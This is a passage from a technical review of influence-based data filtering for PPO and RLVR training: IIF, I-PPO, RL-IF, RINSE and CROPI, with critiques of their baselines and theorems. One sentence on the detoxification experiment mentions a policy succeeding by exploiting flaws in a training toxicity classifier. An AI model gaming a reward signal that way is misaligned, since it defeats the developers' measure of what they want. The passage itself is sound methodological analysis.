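To test this directly, Hu and colleagues took individual rounds, removed every record with a negative return score, and trained again from the same starting parameters. Training on the filtered buffer usually led to a higher test return than training on the full one, while removing a similar number of random records usually led to a lower return. They ran these tests with three random seeds.

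Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) applies the idea throughout training. In each round, it collects a buffer of records, scores them at the starting parameters, drops some of those with negative scores, and trains on the rest. The improved policy then collects the next buffer. The table shows the share of negative-scoring records dropped and the reduction in the running time needed to match ordinary PPO's best return.

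| Task | Negative records dropped | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 50% | 31% |
| MiniGrid (finding a goal with limited sight) | 12.5% | 72% |
| Acrobot (swinging up an arm) | 50% | 55% |
| Highway (driving in traffic) | 50% | 60% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 12.5% | 44% |
| BipedalWalker (walking on rough ground) | 6.25% | 29% |

The method reduced the number of training rounds by 20% to 67%, and its final policy was better than PPO's on almost every task. Random filtering was clearly worse than ordinary PPO, so training on less data alone cannot explain the gain. The reductions are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several filtering shares and reported the best one for each task, while PPO ran mostly with default settings. The networks were also tiny, typically two layers of 64 units.

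The same approach also worked on a language model. The researchers used PPO to make GPT-Neo, an older open model with 2.7 billion parameters, less toxic. In each round, the model continued 256 short prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The final test used different prompts and a different classifier, so the model could not succeed merely by exploiting flaws in the training classifier.

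IIF dropped all responses with negative scores, about half of each buffer. A round then took 45 seconds, including 2 for scoring, instead of 88. IIF matched PPO's performance after a third as many rounds and in 17% of the time. It converged at a higher reward after about half as many rounds and in a quarter of the time, the fourfold speedup that Hu and colleagues report.

Roughly half of that speedup comes from training on half as many responses per round, which any filter that discards as many responses would provide. The rest comes from needing fewer rounds, which depends on which responses the filter keeps. With $f^{\text{return}}$ as the target instead of $f^{\text{seq}}$, the model improved faster than PPO at first but levelled off at about the same reward.

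### Scoring responses against worked solutions

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* applies the idea to reasoning, with a target from outside the buffer. Its method, Influence-Guided PPO (I-PPO), uses prompts with human-preferred worked solutions. These come from a dataset's validation split or, where there is none, from a tenth of its training data. Writing $y_j^*$ for the worked solution to prompt $x_j$, the target is their average log-probability:

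$$f(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\log\pi_\theta(y_j^*\mid x_j).$$

I-PPO computes the gradient of this target at the current policy, then scores each response by the inner product of that gradient with the gradient of the response's PPO objective. It discards responses with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores. Training stops when no response in the buffer has a positive score.

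An external target removes the dependence on the buffer's majority but introduces a dependence on how the solutions were written. If all tokens of a response have the same advantage $\hat A$, the policy part of the score at the start of the round is proportional to

$$\hat A\;\big(\nabla f\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big).$$

A correct response gets a negative score if making it more likely would make the worked solutions less likely. A wrong response can also get a negative score if it resembles the worked solutions so closely that making it less likely would make them less likely too.

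The study starts from five models with one to eight billion parameters, each fine-tuned on example solutions, and compares I-PPO with PPO, GRPO and the starting models. The tasks are school and competition mathematics, Olympiad physics, and multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In each iteration, the model writes eight responses to each of 64 prompts, and the reward depends only on the final answer. The table shows the percentage of all sampled responses that were correct on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

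| Model | Fine-tuned only | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 39.3 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 69.9 |
| Phi-3-4B | 65.4 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 33.0 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 68.3 |

I-PPO beat PPO by an average of 8.3 points on this measure across the five models. The gap was only 2.8 points when each question was scored by its most common answer, and 1.5 points for the share of questions with at least one correct response. The filter mostly made the models more consistent on questions they could already solve.

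The improvement was statistically significant in 36 of 45 comparisons across three datasets and three measures. But the standard errors come from five runs of each trained model, so they probably leave out variation between separate training runs.

Scoring took 0.12 seconds per response, or about a minute for the 512 responses in a buffer, so I-PPO was slower per step than PPO at first. As training went on, more responses scored negatively, the buffers shrank, and the steps became faster. In the run with Rho-1B on GSM8K, negative scores outnumbered positive ones by steps 200 to 300 of 382, and the whole run took less time than PPO's.

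Discarding a random half of the buffer lowered performance relative to the full method, as did keeping the filter but dropping the weights. Using only 75% of the worked solutions lowered it slightly, and using 50% lowered it more. PPO with a separate reward model that grades each step of a mathematical solution came close to I-PPO on mathematics but failed on physics and the everyday questions.

I-PPO uses the held-out solutions in every iteration, whereas PPO and GRPO learn only from whether the final answer is right. Because I-PPO keeps only responses whose gradients raise the probability of those solutions, it is, to first order, indirectly training on them. None of these variants adds some ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions to PPO, a baseline that would show how much of I-PPO's gain comes from the extra data.

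The study also tested whether the scores detect flawed reasoning behind correct answers. GPT-4o sorted the correct responses into sound reasoning, faulty logic, nonsense and shortcuts that skip steps. Its labels matched human labels on 93 of 100 responses. On mathematics, 27% of LLaMA's correct responses with negative scores used shortcuts, compared with 11% of those with positive scores. Faulty logic appeared in 2.1% and 0.8%, respectively. The other models showed the same pattern.

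So the scores carry information about reasoning that the reward lacks, but they are poor at detecting flawed reasoning in any single response. GPT-4o found one of the three kinds of flaw in 29% of LLaMA's negatively scored correct responses and 41% of Rho's, so by its labels, most of the correct responses that I-PPO discarded were sound.

Some of the supposed flaws are also only brevity. One response reasoned that with three dogs for every two cats, 14 cats means 21 dogs. This is correct and complete, yet it scored negatively, and the paper presents it as an example of a shortcut. In a separate analysis of the responses' embeddings, positively scored responses tended to show step-by-step arithmetic and end with the answer on its own line in the required format, while negatively scored ones often calculated in only one or two steps. I-PPO may be selecting for the style of the worked solutions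 as much as for valid reasoning. Comparing positively and negatively scored responses of equal length would help test this.

### Better training and correct scores

Both methods beat random filtering, which is good evidence that the scores are useful for choosing data but weaker evidence that a low-scoring record caused harm. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. Rege calls their framework "deliberately local" and instead studies the effect of a record when the learner collects all later data again. Liu and colleagues, who developed RL-IF, call earlier attribution methods for online reinforcement learning "local and heuristic".

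Filtering could speed up training without identifying any bad records. Suppose that along the buffer's average direction, each record's gradient is 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. About 46% of the records then score negatively by chance, even though all come from the same distribution. Dropping them raises the average gradient in that direction from 1 to about 8.4. Even with roughly half as many updates, the policy moves about 4.5 times as far in that direction, much as it would with a higher learning rate.

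Limits on gradient size, which Hu and colleagues use in the control tasks, and the Adam optimizer both reduce this effect, but they do not remove it, because updates in similar directions still add up to a larger movement. Random filtering does not have this effect, so it is an incomplete control. PPO with a higher learning rate would be a more demanding baseline.

The results for different amounts of filtering are also evidence against treating each score as a separate effect. If every negative score correctly identified a harmful record and the effects added up, dropping all the negative records would work best. On LunarLander, dropping the worst eighth of them reduced the rounds needed to reach a given return by 28% on average, while dropping all of them reduced the rounds by only 9%. On MiniGrid, dropping all of them worked better, with a 75% reduction compared with 68% for the worst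 eighth. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor results of heavy filtering to influences that do not add up. Another likely reason is that the scores describe only the first of up to 320 updates, and a record that opposes the average gradient at the start may be useful later in the round.

The single-round retraining is the best causal evidence because both versions start from the same parameters and buffer, and the outcome is the real return instead of the surrogate. However, it tests only whether the negatively scored records are harmful as a group. Testing individual scores would be practical on the smaller tasks. One round of PPO updates on FrozenLake takes about two seconds, so repeating the round with each of the 2,048 records given zero weight in turn, and the updates in the same order, would take about 70 minutes. The resulting changes in $f^{\text{return}}$ would be true leave-one-out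 effects for that round, and their rank correlation with the scores would measure the accuracy of the one-checkpoint shortcut.

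## Following a rollout's influence through later rounds

RL-IF, Liu and colleagues' method, estimates how one occurrence (one use of one sample in one minibatch) changed the final policy. It follows the occurrence through all later updates, whereas scoring a rollout within one round of PPO leaves out its effect on the policy after that round.

### The effect of removing one occurrence

Suppose training runs for $T$ rounds with $M$ updates in each, and write $\theta_t^{(j)}$ for the parameters after update $j$ of round $t$. The occurrence $z$ belongs to update $l$ of round $k$. Liu and colleagues call its leave-one-out effect RL-LOO:

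$$\text{RL-LOO}(z)=f\big(\tilde\theta_T^{(M)}\big)-f\big(\theta_T^{(M)}\big),$$

where $\tilde\theta_T^{(M)}$ stands for the final parameters if that one update leaves out $z$. The same record keeps its place in every other minibatch. The changed policy collects its own data in every later round, so RL-LOO measures recollection, not replay.

The target $f$ is the surrogate return from the one-round method, except that the states, actions and advantages now come from the final policy. If the advantages are exact, the gradient of this surrogate at the final policy is proportional to the gradient of the true expected return. Liu and colleagues use the negative of this target, but the formulas below use the surrogate return itself, and a positive influence score means the occurrence raised it.

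### How the recursion carries a change forward

RL-IF estimates the effect by tracking a small shift in the parameters, written $\delta$. The occurrence first moves the parameters by its share of one gradient step:

$$\delta_k^{(l)}=-\frac{\eta_k}{b}\nabla\ell\big(\theta_k^{(l-1)},z\big),$$

with $\eta_k$ the learning rate and $b$ the minibatch size.

Each later update starts from slightly different parameters, so its gradient is slightly different too. To first order, the gradient changes by the Hessian times $\delta$. The update therefore multiplies the shift by

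$$A=I-\eta\bar H,$$

where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian of the loss over that minibatch. This is the optimization effect. If the loss curves upward in some direction, the update shrinks the shift in that direction, and if it curves downward, the shift grows.

From round $k+1$ on, the shifted policy also collects different data. The matrix for this sampling effect is

$$B=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\,\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\theta_t)^\top,$$

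where the sum runs over the minibatch and $P_t(x\mid\theta_t)$ is the probability that the policy at the start of round $t$ produces record $x$. The product of $\nabla\log P_t$ with the shift gives the relative change in that probability. If the shift makes $x$ 1% more likely, $B$ adds 1% of the step that $x$ causes.

Together the two matrices give

$$\delta_{\text{after}}=A\,\delta_{\text{before}}+B\,\delta_{\text{start}},$$

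where $\delta_{\text{before}}$ and $\delta_{\text{after}}$ are the shift before and after the update, and $\delta_{\text{start}}$ is the shift at the start of the round, when the policy collected the data.

The second term is absent in round $k$ because the policy had already collected that round's data. At the end of training, the influence score is $\nabla f(\theta_T^{(M)})\cdot\delta_T^{(M)}$. Liu and colleagues call the full version RL-IF-full and the version without $B$ RL-IF-opt.

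The implementation starts with the gradient of the target at the end of training and carries it backward through the transposes of the same matrices, so one backward pass scores every occurrence. Carrying a separate shift forward for each occurrence would be far too slow. Multiplying by $A$ takes one Hessian-vector product, and multiplying by $B$ takes only inner products.

Even RL-IF-full leaves out part of the sampling effect. The probability of collecting a record depends on how often the policy reaches the state and how likely it is to choose the action there, but Liu and colleagues replace $\nabla\log P_t$ with $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which covers only the choice of action. For example, if a shift makes a robot fall over earlier in each episode, different states appear in the data, and this version of $B$ omits that change.

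### A slot machine with one parameter

The earlier slot machine, on which arm 1 pays 1 and arm 0 pays nothing, also shows how large each effect can be. Here the policy has one parameter, the logit $u$, and picks arm 1 with probability $p=\sigma(u)$. Each round is one pull followed by one update with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule, which adds to $u$ the product of $\eta$, the reward, and the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen arm. A pull of arm 1 therefore raises $u$ by $\eta(1-p)$, and a pull of arm 0 leaves $u$ unchanged.

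Suppose an earlier occurrence has shifted $u$ slightly. If the next pull is arm 1, the shifted learner takes a slightly smaller step, because $1-p$ falls as $u$ rises. The shift is multiplied by $1-\eta p(1-p)$. If the pull is arm 0, the shift stays as it is. Averaging over the two pulls gives the optimization effect:

$$\mathbb E[A]=1-\eta p^2(1-p).$$

The shift also makes a pull of arm 1 more likely, which adds

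$$\mathbb E[B]=\eta p(1-p)^2.$$

| Probability of arm 1 | Step size | Carry-over, optimization alone | Carry-over with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9875 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.991 | 1.072 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.919 | 0.928 |

At even odds, ignoring sampling causes an error of 0.125 with a step size of 1 and 0.0125 with a step size of 0.1. The error also depends on $p$. When successes are rare, an early push towards arm 1 persists mainly by producing more successes to learn from, which the optimization effect alone doesn't include.

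A small step size makes ignoring sampling safe over one round, but not necessarily over a whole run, because smaller steps also mean more rounds. While $u$ rises by a small amount $du$, the optimization effect changes the logarithm of the shift by $-p\,du$ and the sampling effect changes it by $(1-p)\,du$. Adding these up as the probability goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$ gives, for very small steps,

$$\text{optimization alone: }\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0},\qquad \text{with sampling: }\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

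The result no longer depends on the step size. If the policy goes from 0.1 to 0.5, optimization alone predicts that 56% of the original shift remains, but the shift actually grows to 278%. If the policy only goes from 0.5 to 0.55, optimization alone predicts 90%, and the actual figure is 99%. Ignoring sampling is therefore safe when the policy changes little between the occurrence and the end of the window. This is compatible with Rege's result that, for a fixed number of rounds, the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

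PPO uses advantages instead of raw rewards, which changes how the total divides between optimization and sampling but not the total itself. If the learner subtracts its expected reward $p$ from each reward, the average optimization factor becomes 1 and the sampling term becomes $\eta p(1-p)(1-2p)$. When $p = 0.5$, ignoring sampling now causes no error on average, but for the policy that goes from 0.1 to 0.5, counting only optimization still gives 100%, while the true figure is 278%.

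### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart the two versions of RL-IF can be. Let $C_t$ be the matrix that carries a shift across the whole of round $t$ with both effects, and $A_t$ the matrix for the optimization effect alone. Over $H$ rounds after the occurrence,

$$\Big\|\prod_t C_t-\prod_t A_t\Big\|\le\big(e^\alpha H^\alpha-1\big)\prod_t\|A_t\|,\qquad \alpha=\frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\;\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

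$G$ bounds the length of one sample's gradient, $\Lambda$ bounds the size of its Hessian, and $L_{\max}$ bounds the average squared length of $\nabla\log P_t$. The theorem assumes that $\eta_0\Lambda<1$ and that the learning rate falls as $\eta_t=\eta_0/(M(t-k))$, so ten rounds after the occurrence it is a tenth of what it was one round after.

The decaying learning rate is essential to the result. Without it, the proof gives a bound that multiplies up from round to round. For example, take a relative gap of at most 10% in the first round after the occurrence:

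| Rounds after the occurrence | Bound with the decaying rate | Bound with a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.75 | about 13,800 |

The experiment settings list a single learning rate for each task and no decay, so the constant-rate column is the relevant one. Even with the decay, the gap grows slowly only if $\alpha$ is small. Liu and colleagues say that the gap grows logarithmically when $\eta_0\Lambda$ is far below 1, but $\alpha$ may not be small under that condition if $G$ or $L_{\max}$ is large. At $\alpha=1$, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

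The condition $\eta_0\Lambda<1$ also appears to fail on Ant, one of the main test tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The learning rate there is 0.0001, and Liu and colleagues measured a largest curvature of about 2,400. Each round makes 20 passes over the data and so has at least 20 updates. For the theorem's first-round rate to match the real one, $\eta_0\Lambda$ must therefore be at least $0.0001\times20\times2400=4.8$. The formula is only a rough guide for these runs because they used Adam, but the theorem does not cover Adam, since it assumes plain gradient descent.

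Finally, the bound on the gap is relative to the product of the norms $\|A_t\|$, which can be much larger than the shift that remains after those rounds. If one round shrinks the first parameter tenfold and the next shrinks the second tenfold, each norm is 1, yet no shift keeps more than a tenth of its size. A gap that is small relative to the product of norms could therefore still change the ranking of the samples. The theorem gives conditions under which sampling matters little, but experiments are needed to show whether it can be ignored in practice.

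### Comparison with retraining

Removing a single record hardly changes a policy, and the randomness of later rollouts hides the change. Liu and colleagues therefore test RL-IF by removing random subsets of records. They report the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation across subsets between the summed influence scores and the measured effects of retraining without each subset. Because the test sums individual scores, a method also scores lower when the records' true effects are not additive.

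The comparison used two consecutive rounds of PPO on Ant and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, with 100 subsets of 4,096 samples each. For every subset, the researchers retrained 32 times, let the changed policy collect new rollouts, and averaged the results. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
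| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF-opt | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF-full | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both tasks, though with three seeds neither difference is clearly larger than chance. The correlations are also low. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variance in the ranks, although noise in the retrained policies limits how high a correlation any method could achieve.

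The two versions of RL-IF are almost identical here, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the sampling effect is marginal. But the test gives sampling little chance to matter, because with two rounds a changed policy collects new data only once, and the policy changes little in that time. The sampling term also leaves out changes in which states the policy visits, so the result shows only that this approximation of the sampling effect adds almost nothing, and the full effect could be larger.

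On FrozenLake, a small grid with holes, the sampling term did seem to help. The researchers used 256 retraining runs to measure individual leave-one-out effects, again over two rounds and with new rollouts. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.687 for RL-IF-full, 0.461 for RL-IF-opt and 0.538 for TracIn. The standard errors of the last two are about 0.16, so even RL-IF-full's advantage here is uncertain.

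A larger sampling effect on FrozenLake would make sense, because the size of $B$ at one update is at most $\eta G\sqrt{L_{\max}}$, and Liu and colleagues measured $\eta\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ as 0.012 on FrozenLake and 0.0012 on both Ant and HalfCheetah. It would be sensible to measure this product and check how much the policy changes over the window before dropping the sampling term on a new task.

One could also keep $B$ for the first few rounds after an occurrence and then drop it. Rege analyses a similar truncation, in which the changed learner collects its own data for $L$ rounds, after which the data follow their original distribution. The truncation error equals the sum of the sampling contributions from the omitted rounds. RL-IF-opt corresponds to $L=0$.

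The evidence for the optimization effect is stronger when the later data stay fixed. An earlier workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), defined the leave-one-out effect with fixed rollout buffers and reported a strong correlation between estimated and retrained effects. In a similar test with RL-IF, the correlation was high and declined slowly as the horizon grew from one round to five. TracIn did well only at a horizon of one.

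### Why a harmful sample can help later

In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, Liu and colleagues found that some samples that steadied the lander looked harmful over a short horizon but beneficial over a longer one. Other samples showed the opposite pattern. One explanation from the recursion is that later updates can undo part of a sample's effect and keep the rest.

For example, suppose an occurrence shifts two parameters by $(-1,\,2)$, and the gradient of the return is $(1,\,0.2)$. The immediate score is $-1+0.4=-0.6$. Many later samples constrain the first parameter, and training on them shrinks its shift to a tenth. Nothing else constrains the second parameter, so its shift stays the same. The total shift is then $(-0.1,\,2)$ and, if the gradient of the return has not changed, the score is $-0.1+0.4=+0.3$. The score becomes positive because later training removed most of the harmful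 shift and none of the helpful one.

The value of an action can also change as the policy improves. Steadying the lander earns little if the policy crashes a few seconds later, but it becomes useful once the policy has learned to touch down. RL-IF accounts for this change by using the final policy's advantages, while a score based on the current policy's advantages would not. This may also explain why one-round scores in LunarLander overrated samples from late in an episode, since the value of those actions depends less on what the policy does next.

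### RINSE

Liu and colleagues turn the scores into a filtering method called RINSE. It works in windows of up to five rounds:

1. Train normally with PPO, saving every buffer and every intermediate set of parameters. Stop the window early if the average return falls.
2. Score all the samples in the window with RL-IF-opt, using the last policy of the window to define the target.
3. Discard a set share of the negatively scored samples, starting with the worst.
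4. Go back to the policy from the start of the window and retrain on the filtered buffers in their original order.

The next window then starts from the retrained policy. RINSE uses a version of PPO with a KL penalty instead of clipping, because clipping makes the gradient jump to zero at a boundary, and first-order estimates are poor across such jumps.

The retraining in step 4 becomes off-policy after the first buffer, which means that the policy learns from data that a different policy collected. The starting policy collected the first buffer, but training on a filtered version of that buffer produces a different policy from the one that collected the second. If the old policy chose some action 2% of the time and the new one chooses it 20% of the time, the action appears in the buffer a tenth as often as the new policy would choose it. PPO's probability ratio compensates by giving each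 instance ten times the weight, so a few records can dominate the update. The ratio does not correct for the missing states that only the new policy would have reached, and the advantages still describe the old policy. RINSE limits these problems by penalizing the policy for moving far from where it began each round of retraining.

These problems grow with the length of the window. In tests on Ant and HalfCheetah, the benefit levelled off at a horizon of four or five rounds, and the longest horizons were sometimes slightly worse.

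The table compares RINSE with IIF, the filter that Hu and colleagues built on one-round scores. Data and time are percentages of what ordinary PPO needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of its best return, averaged over these three levels.

| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE | Best return, PPO | Best return, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 | 75 | 110 | 103 | 734 | 1,643 |
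| HalfCheetah | 58 | 45 | 75 | 64 | 1,317 | 1,470 |
| LunarLander | 53 | 50 | 76 | 90 | 99 | 195 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 | 47 | 95 | 68 | 48 | 146 |
| Hopper | 72 | 64 | 95 | 89 | 365 | 431 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 54 | 133 | 116 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

RINSE needed less data than IIF on every task, and Liu and colleagues report that it used 42.8% fewer rollouts than PPO on average. It saved only about 12% of the time on average, because scoring and retraining made each round 62% to 128% longer. On Ant and FrozenLake, RINSE took longer than PPO to reach the same return. It is therefore most useful where collecting data takes a lot of time or money, as with slow simulators or physical robots.

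RINSE's success does not show that the sampling effect is small, because the retraining in step 4 reuses the saved buffers. Within a window, removing a sample therefore cannot change the other data. RL-IF-opt estimates this replay effect. Sampling matters for RINSE only between windows, and the scores do not cover effects on later windows.

RINSE also reduced toxicity in GPT-Neo, the 2.7-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues had used. Each round had 64 responses and 32 updates, the window was two rounds long, and both filters had a discard ratio of 10%. RINSE reduced toxicity on a separate test set more than three times as fast as PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF, although each step took about 1.5 times as long as in PPO. At equal toxicity, its responses were at least as fluent and varied as those of PPO. The comparison with IIF is less favorable to RINSE than it looks. Hu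 and colleagues had reported a fourfold speedup over PPO with IIF when they discarded all responses with negative scores. The training setups differ, but a 10% discard ratio may be too low for IIF.

### Errors that build up along the run

RL-IF belongs to a family of trajectory-based estimators, which follow a small change through the recorded steps of a training run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied the errors of such estimators in supervised learning and sorted them into three groups:

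- **Configuration errors** arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model, such as a different optimizer or order of data.
- **Algorithmic errors** come from approximations in the formula, mainly from treating each update as linear in the shift.
- **System errors** come from rounding and from hardware that does not repeat a calculation exactly. These were small.

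The largest configuration error came from the optimizer. Most formulas, including RL-IF's, assume plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues derive a recursion for AdamW that tracks both the parameters and the optimizer's two running averages. To compare it with the gradient-descent formula, they removed single samples from one step of AdamW training and continued the run. The table shows the rank correlations between each method's estimates and the measured effects.

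| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (CNN) | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Small image network (CNN) | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Using the correct optimizer helped in every setting and raised the correlation by at least 74% on the two language models. RL-IF's datamodeling scores were about 0.2 on Ant and HalfCheetah, which both used Adam, so the optimizer mismatch could explain part of the remaining error. The scores were still useful for filtering despite the mismatch. RINSE's advantage over IIF in data use was larger on the three tasks with Adam than on the three with plain gradient descent.

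The algorithmic error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the sample and the end of training. For samples near the end of a run, the AdamW formula ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested, but it was much less accurate for samples near the beginning. A longer look-ahead captures more of a sample's later effects but adds more error. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose training data for a small image network, the best look-ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

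*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper limit for MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step. The paper tested small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, this compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 45% of the influence scores overflowed. Clipping the gradient prevented the overflow, but the datamodeling scores were still only 0.17 and 0.22, not distinguishable from chance in that test. In windows of 100 steps, MAGIC's datamodeling scores were between 0.86 and 0.99 on the larger model. In one window of 400 steps on the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08.

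These results support using short windows in reinforcement learning too, though neither study tested them there. RINSE's toxicity runs follow a sample through at most 64 updates, within the range where the supervised estimates were accurate. On Ant, a window of five rounds has at least 100 updates, and more if each pass over the data is split into minibatches. Leaving out the sampling effect would also count as a configuration error under Deng and colleagues' classification, because the formula would then treat the data as fixed even though the policy generates it.

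Influence scores that are accurate for one training run may not predict influence in the next. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of individual text blocks barely correlated with the old one (at most 0.09). Patterns across types of data carried over, however. In every run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, which means that individual blocks of these types had large effects in both directions. Totals by type of data are therefore likely to be more useful for planning another training run than a list of the most influential samples.

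## Scoring prompts instead of rollouts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the prompts are the only data fixed before training. Each prompt is a problem with a known answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the policy's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The policy generates new rollouts each time a problem comes up in training, so a developer can choose the prompts but not the rollouts.

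### An average over possible rollouts

Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the pass rate, the probability that the policy solves problem $x$. Its gradient is an average over everything the policy might write:

$$\nabla p_\theta(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

If a training step on a prompt $x$ moves the parameters by $\eta\,\nabla p_\theta(x)$, the pass rate $p_\theta(x')$ on a validation problem $x'$ changes by about $\eta\,\nabla p_\theta(x')\cdot\nabla p_\theta(x)$. The inner product is the prompt's influence score for that step. It estimates the effect of the next small update, whereas the leave-one-out effect of a prompt covers all its rollouts over a whole run.

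*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that for rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the expected length of the gradient but not its direction. The proof does not cover the common form of GRPO that averages over each response's tokens.

In practice, a researcher has to estimate the gradient from a few rollouts. If they all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the estimate. With eight rollouts, the probability of this is $p^8+(1-p)^8$:

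$$0.9^8+0.1^8\approx0.43,\qquad 0.5^8+0.5^8\approx0.008.$$

A problem therefore gives no gradient 43% of the time if its pass rate is 0.9, less than 1% of the time if it is 0.5, and 85% of the time if it is 0.02. Even when the rewards differ, the estimate depends on which responses the policy samples.

### CROPI reuses stored responses

Generating rollouts is slow. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, timed a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that generating a batch took 320 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for a forward and backward pass. Their method, CROPI, has the starting model $\pi_0$ answer every training prompt several times before training, then reuses these responses to score prompts for later versions of the policy. With $K$ stored responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$, the estimated gradient is

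$$\hat g(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_t\hat A_k\,\nabla\rho_{k,t},\qquad \rho_{k,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid x,y_{k,<t})}{\pi_0(y_{k,t}\mid x,y_{k,<t})},$$

where the advantage $\hat A_k$ comes from the stored rewards. This is GRPO's gradient without clipping, with the starting model as the policy that collected the data.

CROPI compresses a gradient by keeping a random 1% of its entries and applying a random projection to them. In a test on 50 prompts, projecting the full gradient preserved only about 13% of each prompt's nearest neighbours, close to chance, while keeping just a tenth of the entries before projecting preserved nearly 80%. The full projection should work at least as well in exact arithmetic, so Zhu and colleagues suspect rounding errors in the 16-bit numbers.

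Training then alternates between selection and GRPO:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between each prompt's gradient and the average gradient of each validation set, which has at most 100 problems.
2. Rank the prompts separately for each validation set and add up the reciprocals of their ranks.
3. Train on the top 10% of prompts for 100 or 200 steps, then score the whole pool again with the new policy.

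Adding reciprocal ranks favors prompts that rank near the top for one validation set over prompts that rank fairly high for all of them. A prompt ranked 10th for one validation set and 10,000th for another scores 0.1001, while a prompt ranked 100th for both scores 0.02.

Zhu and colleagues used a pool of 47,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks that supplied the validation problems. Its initial accuracy was 64.2%.

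| Training prompts | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| Random 10%, redrawn in each phase | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Top 10% by influence, chosen once | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| CROPI | 69.5 | 70.3 |

CROPI trained 2.66 times as fast as full-data GRPO in steps, and it reached 70% accuracy 2.17 times as fast in hours. The difference in accuracy is much smaller because the curves are nearly flat around 70%. After 24 hours, CROPI was at 69.9% and GRPO at 69.3%, and their best results within 2,000 steps were 71.1% and 70.2%. The final gain on the targeted benchmarks was 1.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

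Gains this small are hard to confirm. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules for selecting or reweighting rollouts with uniform sampling, using 12 random seeds, and none was clearly better. It did not test selection by gradient similarity, but the comparison shows how many runs it takes to establish a one-point gain.

CROPI also benefits from choosing the right source of data. By step 800, 99 of the 100 highest-scoring prompts for GSM8K came from GSM8K's own training set.

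### What happens as the policy drifts

Like the probability ratio in RINSE's retraining, CROPI's ratios correct for how likely the current policy is to write each token, but not for how likely it is to write the text before that token. Suppose the starting model begins half its solutions with algebra and half with trial and error, while the current policy uses algebra 90% of the time. The stored responses give the two methods equal weight, so the later steps of trial-and-error solutions count five times as much as they should. Multiplying the ratios over all earlier tokens would remove this bias but make the estimate very noisy.

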